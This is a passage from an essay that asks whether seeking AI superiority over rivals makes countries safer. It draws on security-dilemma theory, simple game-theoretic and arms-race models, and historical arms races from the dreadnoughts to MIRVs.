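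Another difficulty is that many movements classified as nonviolent included riots or attacks on police stations, as Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018). They also found that such unarmed violence often accompanied steps towards democracy. Alexei Anisin argued in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) that the data also leave out relevant campaigns. These criticisms weaken the case for strict nonviolence more than the case for choosing unarmed mass movements over guerrilla war.

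A more basic limit is that most of these campaigns were struggles between a population and its own government, so they bear only indirectly on whether the United States could hold back in AI without encouraging China. Nonviolent campaigns had a large advantage when they aimed to overthrow a government but only a slight one against foreign occupation, and no nonviolent campaign for secession succeeded, compared with four of 41 violent ones. A foreign army depends less on the people it occupies, and its soldiers have fewer relatives among them. The evidence shows that unarmed people can defeat an armed government, so Orwell was wrong to suppose that despots have only physical force to fear. But it gives no reason to think that such movements could deter a missile strike or a cyberattack.

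### The Pope's "unarmed and disarming" peace

Pope Leo XIV addressed rivalry between states more directly in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, *Peace be with you all: Towards an "unarmed and disarming" peace*. According to Catholic News Service's *Pope urges people to protect, cultivate even smallest signs of peace, hope*, he noted that global military spending had risen by 9.4 per cent in 2024 and that many leaders present such increases as a justified response to threats from others. He worried that people would come to think it a fault not to be "sufficiently prepared for war", which is close to the charge that restraint is naive.

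In the message, Leo also criticized a logic of deterrence based on fear and domination by force, and warned against leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, according to a Polish summary from Vatican News in wPolityce's *Światowy Dzień Pokoju. Papież kieruje przesłanie*. He has since chosen "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace" as part of the theme for the 2027 World Day of Peace, ICN's *60th World Day of Peace theme* reports.

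Leo looks to trust instead of deterrence. Noroeste's *Paz desarmada y desarmante* (2026) highlights a passage Leo quotes from the encyclical *Pacem in Terris* (1963), in which John XXIII wrote that lasting peace can rest only on mutual trust, not on a balance of military forces. John XXIII added that disarmament is impossible unless it is complete and reaches people's consciences, so that everyone works sincerely to remove the fear of war. He published the encyclical six months after the Cuban missile crisis, in which the balance of forces had nearly failed.

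Leo's message does not ask one country to disarm while its rivals arm. Trust has to be mutual, and the Catholic Church still teaches that governments have a right to armed self-defence once peaceful means have failed. *A Call for an "Unarmed and Disarming" Peace* (Where Peter Is, 2026) likewise reads Leo as asking all nations to cooperate honestly. Niebuhr's objection still has some force, because the message offers little guidance to a government whose rival does not cooperate. But Leo's remark about threats suggests that the rival may be arming partly because it is afraid, which the naivety charge leaves out.

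## How seeking superiority can make both sides less safe

A country that arms out of fear may buy the same weapons as one that plans a conquest, and its neighbours cannot see its reason for buying them. This uncertainty is at the root of the security dilemma, in which one state's attempts to make itself safer make others less safe. If democracies and their rivals face this dilemma, the superiority required by step 5 could bring on the danger it is meant to prevent.

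### How fear feeds on itself

John Herz, a political scientist who had left Nazi Germany, named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to anarchy, which here means that no higher authority protects groups from one another. Each group gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and nobody ever feels entirely safe. In Herz's account, this can happen even if no group intends to harm another. He thought the problem was as old as human society, and that the nuclear stand-off was only its most extreme form.

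The British historian Herbert Butterfield added a psychological explanation in *History and Human Relations* (1951). He argued that leaders feel their own fear vividly but struggle to imagine that the other side fears them. They know they mean no harm, and forget that the other side cannot see their intentions.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, developed these observations into a theory in his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) and the article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He points out that people can usually protect their homes without threatening anyone, for example by putting bars on the windows, but a navy that can keep a country's own shipping lanes open can also blockade another country's ports.

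Suppose country A cannot be sure what country B wants. Even if B's present leaders are peaceful, they cannot bind their successors. A therefore buys long-range missiles to deter an attack. The missiles would be just as useful for starting a war, so B buys some too. A's leaders know that they never meant to attack, and assume that B's leaders know it too. They can think of no reason for B to arm except aggression, so they buy more missiles, which B's leaders take as proof that they were right about A. Both countries have spent money without becoming safer, and each has evidence of the other's hostility that it lacked at the start.

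Jervis found a clear example in the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, agreed, and said that any country claiming to be its target should remember the Biblical saying about the guilty who flee when no one pursues them. On that reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty would have to mean that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

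In 1903, Britain and Russia were both considering railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. A British army memorandum from that year, which Jervis also quotes, compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building, but didn't mention the best outcome, which was that neither country would build. Palantir's point 5, that rivals will not pause, omits the same possibility.

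Leaders who overlook the security dilemma think the only drawback of additional arms is the expense. When in doubt, they buy more without considering the response their purchases will provoke.

### When to reassure and when to threaten

In his 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two explanations of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, both states are security seekers, which want to keep what they have and arm only out of fear. Each side's threats frighten the other further. The remedy is reassurance, such as limiting one's own arms or meeting the other side's reasonable complaints. In the deterrence model, one side is a greedy state, which wants to expand even when it is secure and will try to if its opponents seem weak or irresolute. Concessions encourage it, so the remedy is strength and a visible willingness to use it.

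Threatening a frightened state confirms its fears, but reassuring a greedy one invites an attack. British leaders in the 1930s thought more conciliation could have prevented the First World War, and treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis writes that their policy was well designed for a Germany that wanted only security, but that it "helped destroy Europe". In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) adds that Stalin apparently approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. A clearer threat might have prevented that war.

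The opposite mistake is harder to document, because nobody can observe the better relations that reassurance might have brought. But by the 1970s many American officials thought that fear of the United States explained a range of Soviet actions they had earlier taken for aggression. Jervis cites a survey in which 36 per cent of American military officers considered Soviet motives mainly defensive.

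Motives can also be mixed. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which looks offensive. But he probably wanted that pressure for what look like defensive reasons, to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany. According to Jervis, whether the crisis counts as a security dilemma depends on how far back one traces Khrushchev's reasons.

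Better psychology would not remove the problem, because a government can understand that its rival might be afraid and still be unable to tell whether it is. The political scientist Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. His later article *Fear Factor* (2024) describes the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state, which is to strengthen one's military advantages, communicate resolve, and weaken the adversary economically and politically. Advocates of technological superiority recommend much the same. This advice suits a greedy rival, but Glaser argues that policy towards an insecure one has to take the security dilemma into account. Since a government seldom knows which kind it faces, it has to compare the harm of treating an insecure rival as greedy with the harm of treating a greedy rival as insecure.

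### What makes restraint affordable

A simple game shows how that comparison works. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers give the value of each outcome to the country that is choosing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome for each country is for both to hold back, because racing costs money and makes war more likely. The worst is to hold back while the other country races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a rabbit.

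Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint does at least as well as racing only if p is at least 2/3. A country that puts the chance at 60 per cent will race, even though it expects its rival to hold back and would prefer that neither raced. If the rival reasons the same way, both get 2 when they could have had 4.

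If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which exceeds 4p for any probability p. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which trust no longer helps, because even a country certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing. Much of the dispute about superiority is about the payoff for racing alone. People who expect a lead to bring safety and a good settlement will put it above 4, while people who expect a lead to make the rival frightened and dangerous will put it below 4.

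Restraint can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if countries face the same choice repeatedly, since each can retaliate the next time if the other cheats. Jervis recommends breaking a large agreement into small steps, so that neither side loses much before it finds out whether the other is cheating. Inspections also help countries detect cheating before they lose much. But neither measure would be much use if one successful act of cheating could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, because the other side would have no later chance to retaliate.

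If the payoff for racing alone is again 3, but the country holding back while its rival races gets 1.5 instead of 0, restraint is worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p) and the threshold falls to 1/3. Holding back can then be the better choice even if the country thinks its rival will probably race. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what others do, and its restraint makes them less likely to arm. Some opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that America had this margin of safety, whereas supporters warned that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

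A technological lead might also provide such a margin. Aschenbrenner relies on this when he says that a leader two years ahead could stop to work on safety. But the lead also makes the follower more vulnerable. Suppose it lowers the follower's payoff for holding back alone from 0 to −2. The follower will then hold back only if it thinks the leader is at least 80 per cent likely to do the same. Jervis therefore prefers what he calls passive invulnerability, which protects a state without enabling it to threaten others. Missiles that can survive a first strike provide it, as long as they do not threaten the other side's missiles.

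Making a race worse for both sides can help too. If mutual racing is worth 1 instead of 2, the threshold in the original game falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But if both countries like racing alone best and mutual racing least, the game becomes Chicken. Each then has a reason to commit to racing in the hope that the other will give way.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, to superintelligence. They argue that a technology that could overwhelm every army would also endanger the country that built it, because a rival might attack to stop the project, the developers might lose control of the system, or the few people in charge might seize power. So they value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. With these values, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will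 also hold back is more than one in nine. The threshold is low because they judge that even the winner would do badly, and an advocate of racing who expects a safe victory would choose other numbers.

They also show why a government might race despite seeing the danger. Suppose it believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, but that abstaining carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. The government will choose to build unless an agreement lowers the chance of China building it to less than 10 per cent.

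### Richardson's equations

The game describes one decision, but an arms race, a rapid build-up in which each side responds to the other, takes years. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who drove ambulances during the First World War, modelled this process with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. The first country arms faster the more arms its rival has (k measures how strongly it reacts) and more slowly the more it already has, because arms are expensive (a measures how strongly the cost restrains it). The term g stands for grievances or ambitions that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. For the second country, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g. If ab is greater than kl, the effect of cost outweighs the countries' reactions to each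 other, and arms settle at a steady level. If kl is greater and both countries have grievances, arms grow without limit.

Two identical countries with a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 10 each settle at a level of 50 if k and l are 0.3, because 0.3 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 + 10 = 0. If k and l are 0.6, there is no level at which both stop. Each would be adding 15 units a year at a level of 50 and 20 units a year at 100, so the race keeps accelerating.

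The first country stops adding arms when x = (k/a)y + g/a. In the stable case, it wants 60 per cent of its rival's arms plus a fixed 20 units. In the runaway case, it wants 120 per cent plus 20 units, and the race has no end because both countries want to be ahead.

If only the first country wants to be ahead, seeking 120 per cent of its rival's arms plus 20 units while the second seeks 60 per cent plus 20, they settle at about 157 and 114. The first country gets its lasting lead, but only because the second accepts it, and both are more than twice as heavily armed as the two countries that settled at 50. If one of those two countries stopped reacting to its rival and kept only its fixed 20 units, the rival would come down from 50 to 32. One-sided restraint thus lowers the rival's arms but leaves the restrained country behind. Whether this matters depends on whether 20 units are enough to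 deter an attack.

Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The countries in his model cannot look ahead, negotiate or elect a government that reacts less strongly. The model also combines all arms into one quantity, so it does not distinguish a fortress from a tank, or a better weapon from a larger number of old ones. It does not predict when a race will end in war. Rising military spending in two countries does not prove that they are reacting to each other, since arms manufacturers and generals may press for higher spending on both sides. Evidence that countries react as the equations assume has to come from elsewhere.

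### Jervis's four worlds

How strongly a country must react depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Jervis separates this into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If defence is cheaper, a state can answer a rival's large increase with a smaller one, and the arms race subsides. The second is whether it is better, with existing forces, to strike first or to wait. If striking first brings a large advantage, even a state that wants peace may attack in a crisis because it fears waiting.

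His second variable is whether other countries can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If they can, a state that fears attack can protect itself without alarming anyone, and a state that starts buying offensive arms gives others warning. The two variables combine to produce four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous. Security seekers behave like aggressors, and crises easily become wars. | A security dilemma exists, but both sides can be fairly safe if they react with restraint. |
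| Offensive and defensive arms can be told apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Security seekers get some warning. | Doubly stable. Security seekers have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

Jervis thinks that most periods of history come closest to the world in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive arms look alike. Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, largely because its leaders overestimated the power of attack. He argues that they could have lived in the doubly stable world if they had understood what trenches and machine guns would do. Governments' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can therefore matter as much as which one actually does.

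Nuclear weapons reverse the usual distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. When each side's safety rests on its ability to retaliate, a weapon that threatens cities is defensive, because its owner can credibly use it only in reply to an attack. A system that protects cities, or that finds the other side's missiles, is offensive, because it would let its owner attack without facing retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this logic in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences. By the same logic, Aschenbrenner's superintelligence that can locate a rival's submarines would be an offensive weapon even if the government that held it only wanted to be safe. Jervis had earlier written that a state which knows it would never exploit such a capability is likely to believe that nobody could object to it.

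It is often difficult to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga joked that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are looking at. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to protect its advancing troops. Software is even harder to classify, since a program that finds security flaws can be used to repair them or to exploit them. Nobody yet knows whether new military AI technologies will favour attack or defence. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, conclude that this partly determines whether faster military competition in AI makes a great-power war more likely.

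The effects of the balance may also be less regular than Jervis supposed. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, as Jervis would expect, but as attack becomes easier, their welfare falls and then rises.

### Why both sides can have enough but not more

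The offence-defence balance also determines whether two rivals can both have enough forces to be safe, even if one has more. Suppose an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's forces to win. Two countries with 100 units each are both safe, and so are countries with 100 and 80. The naval treaty of 1922 aimed at something like this in the Pacific, where Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands.

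Now suppose a country can win by striking first with only two-thirds of the defender's forces. Two countries with 100 units each could then conquer each other. To be safe, each would need more than one and a half times what the other has, which they cannot both have. Advocates of superiority would be right that sufficiency fails in this case. But to use this argument, they have to show that AI gives attackers a large advantage, even against a nuclear-armed state that can retaliate. Even then, only the leader would be safe, and the follower would have reason to strike before it fell further behind.

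Even if defence has the advantage, two countries can make the problem insoluble by what they demand. Jervis notes that if each feels secure only with a larger army than the other, their shared wish for security doesn't help. He calls a situation like this a "deep" security dilemma. Each side may be willing to give up expansion, but fear of the other's growing power, events outside their control or their own idea of security prevents a settlement. A policy that defines safety as being 12 to 24 months ahead has this problem, because two rivals with that policy could never both be satisfied at the same time.

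### What if the rival really is an aggressor?

Some scholars think the theory neglects aggressive states such as Nazi Germany, which invaded Poland to conquer it, not because it misread Polish intentions. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), the political scientist Randall Schweller asked why states that want only to survive should feel threatened. If every state sought only security and knew that the others did too, none would need to arm. The dilemma therefore depends on the possibility that some states are greedy, and Schweller argued that greedy states drive international conflict, rather than misunderstandings among peaceful ones.

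Schweller is right that states need something to fear, but the possibility of a greedy state can be enough. In the original game, two security seekers will race if each believes there is more than a one-third chance that the other is greedy and will race regardless, even though neither is greedy. His objection is most useful as a warning against assuming that every hostile rival is secretly frightened. Jervis himself observes that people find the security dilemma an attractive explanation of the Cold War because it implies that no one was to blame.

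Shiping Tang, a Chinese political scientist, would prevent that misuse by narrowing the term. In *The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis* (2009), he argued that a genuine security dilemma exists only between security seekers, which threaten each other without meaning to. If one side intends to expand, its victim faces an ordinary threat and no dilemma. This puts a burden of proof on both camps. Critics of superiority cannot show that a race is a security dilemma merely by pointing to an action and a reaction, because a greedy state's victims also react to its arms. Advocates cannot dismiss the possibility merely by pointing to a rival's build-up, because a frightened state builds up too. (Whether China is mainly frightened or greedy is a question about China that the theory cannot answer.)

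Offensive realists object that great powers compete for power even when all they want is security, because no state can know what others will want in ten or 20 years, and a state is safest when it is much stronger than everyone else. On this view, a state acting out of fear behaves much like a greedy one. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, describes competition between great powers as endemic throughout the past 226 years. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. He rejects Jervis and Glaser's claim that a favourable offence-defence balance can let great powers escape the dilemma, and thinks the record from 1871 to 1990 supports him.

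If offensive realists are right, reassurance will seldom work, and a democracy that holds back is taking a real risk. This is the best theoretical support for seeking superiority. But under the same theory, Beijing has the same reasons to seek it as Washington. The theory predicts that a rival will keep trying to overturn an American lead, and it gives that rival no reason to trust the United States for being a democracy. It therefore fits badly with Amodei's hope that adversaries would eventually accept the coalition's offer and stop competing. Rosato also allows that the intensity of great-power competition varies. That intensity could determine whether there is peace or war, and a government can affect it by what it builds.

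### How a frightened state can show that it is frightened

Glaser and another political scientist, Andrew Kydd, have studied whether a security seeker can prove that it is one. Saying so proves little, since a greedy state would say the same. It has to send a costly signal, an action that a greedy state would lose too much by imitating. Suppose that either kind of state gains 15 from winning a rival's trust. If a security seeker withdraws tanks from a border, it loses 5 because it becomes a little less safe. A greedy state that does the same loses 30 because it gives up the conquest it was planning. Withdrawing the tanks therefore leaves the security seeker 10 better off and the greedy state 15 worse off, so only the security seeker will do it.

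Real signals are less clear-cut, but they can still change what a rival should do. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is frightened and will hold back, and a 50 per cent chance that it is greedy and will race. In the original game this is below the threshold of 2/3, so the government races. The rival then withdraws its tanks, which 80 per cent of frightened states and 20 per cent of greedy ones would do. The chance that the rival is frightened rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80 per cent. This is above the threshold, so holding back is now the better choice.

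In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd used this reasoning to explain how the Cold War ended. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, whatever the West did. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to do this. Glaser has suggested other ways to send the same message, such as signing arms control agreements and shifting money from offensive to defensive forces. A state can also build fewer weapons than it could.

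These signals have limits. Evan Montgomery, in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that Glaser and others give an incomplete account of what military reassurance can do. A state that concedes enough to convince a rival usually becomes more vulnerable, and a favourable offence-defence balance rarely solves this problem. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, goes further and claims that neither a state's behaviour nor its domestic character is a reliable guide to its intentions. A signal cannot guarantee that the next leader will have the same aims. But a government can act on a signal without being certain, and in the example it needed to be only two-thirds confident.

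Kydd's work also gives critics of superiority a reason for caution. In his model, states learn from each other's signals and form true beliefs about each other more often than false ones. If two countries remain hostile after many chances to reassure each other, this is some evidence that at least one of them is greedy. The evidence is weaker if neither has tried a costly signal. A government committed to superiority will find it hard to send one, because to be believed it would have to give up the capabilities that give it the lead.

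## What earlier arms races show

Seeking superiority could in theory leave both sides less safe, and history shows whether it has. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name two dangers familiar from past arms races: a rival may overtake the country that began ahead, and the race may set off a war. Both happened in the twentieth century, but some leaders kept their lead, and one rival gave up. For five of these races, we can ask what the leading country feared, whether it was right, how its rival responded, and whether the leader was safer afterwards.

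| Race | What the leader feared | Was it right? | How the rival responded | Was the leader safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, 1898–1914 | Losing command of the sea | About German aims, yes; about the pace, no | Built quickly, then turned to its army | It kept the sea, but war came |
| Atomic bomb, 1942–49 | A German bomb | No | The Soviet Union built its own | For some years |
| Missile gap, 1957–62 | Hundreds of Soviet missiles | No | Missiles in Cuba, then a large build-up | For some years |
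| Multiple warheads, 1970–80 | Soviet missile defences | Mostly no | Copied the idea on bigger missiles | No |
| American build-up, 1980s | Soviet superiority | Partly | Alarm, then concessions | Yes, but the reason is disputed |

### Britain, Germany and the dreadnoughts

Britain imported more than half its food, so a stronger navy could have starved it. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898 under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who wanted two capital ships for every three that Britain had. Dirk Bönker, in 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, describes Tirpitz's fleet as both a deterrent and a means of pressing Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. The British were therefore right to think that Germany was building the fleet against them.

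Britain's technical lead then made its naval position less secure. In 1904 it had 39 modern battleships, built or on the way, and Germany had 24. HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in 1906, carried ten heavy guns instead of the usual four, and its steam turbines made it faster than older battleships. It outclassed every other battleship, including Britain's, so both countries had to start again with far fewer ships of the new type.

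In 1909 British ministers suspected that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, and warned Parliament that it might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Britain ordered eight in a single year, but Germany had only nine by spring 1912.

Britain stayed ahead in the naval race, and Bönker thinks it had won almost as soon as the race started. Eric Dorn Brose, in 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, counts 34 British dreadnoughts and battle cruisers (a faster, less heavily armoured type) in 1914–15, with three more on the way, and 22 German ones, with four more on the way. Bönker's count, which includes ships under construction, is 45 to 26. Germany also had to pay for a huge army. In 1913 it spent £78.3 million on its army and £23.8 million on its navy, while Britain spent £48.8 million on its navy.

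War came anyway, and historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to it. Brose argues that fear of German sea power helped bring Britain into the war, because Germany could have swept the French navy from the seas if Britain had stayed neutral. He adds that Britain seized two dreadnoughts that its shipyards had just built for Turkey, which helped push Turkey to Germany's side. Bönker holds that the race did not cause the decision for war. In his view, it made the two countries distrust each other, and losing it fed a panic in Berlin that led Germany to take greater risks in July 1914. Some historians of the Royal Navy play the race down further, because Britain also worried about France and Russia. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) rejects this view and calls the race "a genuine contest".

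The growth of armies is more clearly linked to the war. Russia had adopted a programme that would enlarge its peacetime army by 45 per cent by 1917. The chief of the German General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, believed that Germany could win in 1914 but not much later. "We are ready—the sooner, the better for us," he said that June. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted afterwards that it had been, in a way, a preventive war. Germany attacked because it thought it had an advantage and expected to lose it. The same danger arises whenever a rival is closing a country's lead.

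British superiority at sea kept the German fleet in port for most of the First World War, prevented an invasion and allowed Britain to blockade Germany, as the navy had promised. But it did not deter the war, in which more than 700,000 British servicemen died.

### The atomic bomb

The American bomb project grew out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that its scientists knew what the Americans knew, which was roughly true. But that year German officials decided that a bomb would take too long and cost too much to affect the war, and they kept only a modest research effort.

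British intelligence had worked this out by the end of 1943, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, would not accept the conclusion as final while any definite possibility of a German bomb remained. In November 1944 the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who was following the Allied armies with the Alsos intelligence mission, examined captured papers in Strasbourg and found that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later description of the papers as "irrefutable documentary evidence". He was less sure at the time, and Groves did not accept the conclusion as final until the Allies had seized Germany's scientists and materials in the spring of 1945.

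The project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only scientist to leave once the German threat had gone. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the most common reason others stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. He also remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked him, but a writer in The New York Review of Books who discussed it with him says it was not what finally made him leave.

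The Soviet Union was already interested in an atomic bomb. Georgii Flerov, a young physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He guessed that the Americans had a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942, according to The New York Review of Books. Stalin approved a small research programme that September. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, dates the crash programme to the destruction of Hiroshima. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a special committee under his police chief, Lavrentii Beria. By the late 1940s hundreds of thousands of people were working on the bomb, many of them prisoners building the plants.

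The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, the historian Houghton notes. Spies in the American project had helped, but David Holloway, who wrote the standard history from Soviet archives, estimates that they saved only one or two years, according to The Irish Times (2026). American officials, who had earlier overestimated the German programme, had underestimated the Soviet one.

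The four-year monopoly brought less influence than Washington had hoped. Stalin took a hard line over Europe's borders, which Holloway believes was partly to show that the bomb could not intimidate him. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, although they could not carry atomic bombs. Holloway calls nuclear weapons' role in worsening relations "subtle but important". Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko go further. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of their book, they argue that the bomb pushed the two countries into confrontation because Stalin was certain that the Americans meant to use it against him. Yet Stalin never attacked the aircraft supplying Berlin, and some scholars credit the monopoly with part of this caution. The bomb could have had both effects, since a frightened government can be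 stubborn in negotiations and still avoid a war.

American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet Union from building a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen any American decision to hold back as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead anyway. If he was right, the United States needed its own hydrogen bomb to avoid facing a Soviet monopoly. That is a good argument for having the weapon, but it does less to justify the roughly 20,000 warheads the United States had by about 1960, when the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many.

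### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and many Americans believed him. In the winter of 1959–60, US intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready to launch by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

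In June 1961 US intelligence agencies still thought the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 intercontinental missile launchers. New satellite photographs showed how few sites existed, and in September the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Even this was too high, because the Soviet Union probably had four in service. The United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles, 80 missiles on submarines, and over a thousand bombers.

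Kennedy went ahead with a large build-up anyway, and the United States settled on 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so many if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He had bought them as insurance against what the Soviet Union might do.

In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that the United States was far ahead. Khrushchev's bluff had failed, and he could not quickly build enough intercontinental missiles to make it true, but he had plenty of shorter-range ones that could reach American cities from Cuba. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Kremlin records for *Khrushchev's Cold War* (2006), treat correcting this imbalance as one of his motives for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, along with Berlin and the defence of Cuba.

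Defenders of superiority can point out that Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, perhaps partly because of American nuclear strength. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig compared 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. But in 1962 the United States also had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Also in 2013, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 coercive threats and found that nuclear weapons did little to help states make others back down. American superiority may well have won the United States better terms in 1962, but it had also helped to cause the crisis.

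The American nuclear lead did not last either. After the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles and the United States had 1,054.

### Several warheads on one missile

In the late 1960s American planners worried that the Soviet Union was building defences that could shoot down incoming missiles. They responded with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile drop warheads on several targets and so overwhelm a defence. The fear was largely mistaken. The Soviet Union did put a few dozen interceptors around Moscow, but a much larger system that worried the Americans turned out to be designed to shoot down aircraft. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences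 removed most of the reason for MIRVs, but the United States, which had begun to deploy them in 1970, kept adding more.

MIRVs also make it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys 50 missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 50. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80.

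The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975, so the American lead lasted about five years. Soviet missiles were also bigger. The Soviet Union deployed 308 of the largest, which NATO called the SS-18. Each could carry ten warheads, enough in total for nearly three per American silo. By the end of the 1970s many American strategists were warning of a "window of vulnerability" in which a surprise attack could destroy almost all of the country's land-based missiles. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser when the United States began deploying MIRVs, said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

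Soviet documents suggest that the window was less dangerous than it looked. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig used the papers of a Soviet official, Vitalii Kataev, to show that Soviet missiles were less accurate than American intelligence believed, and too inaccurate to attack the silos reliably. The United States also had missiles on submarines, which the Soviet Union could not find. But American land-based missiles were still more exposed than if neither country had had MIRVs, and fear of a Soviet attack helped justify a new American missile with ten warheads.

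The Soviet Union might have developed MIRVs even if the United States had not. That possibility makes the American decision to develop them easier to excuse, but it was also a good reason for the United States to consider before 1970 what effects Soviet MIRVs would have.

### The 1980s build-up

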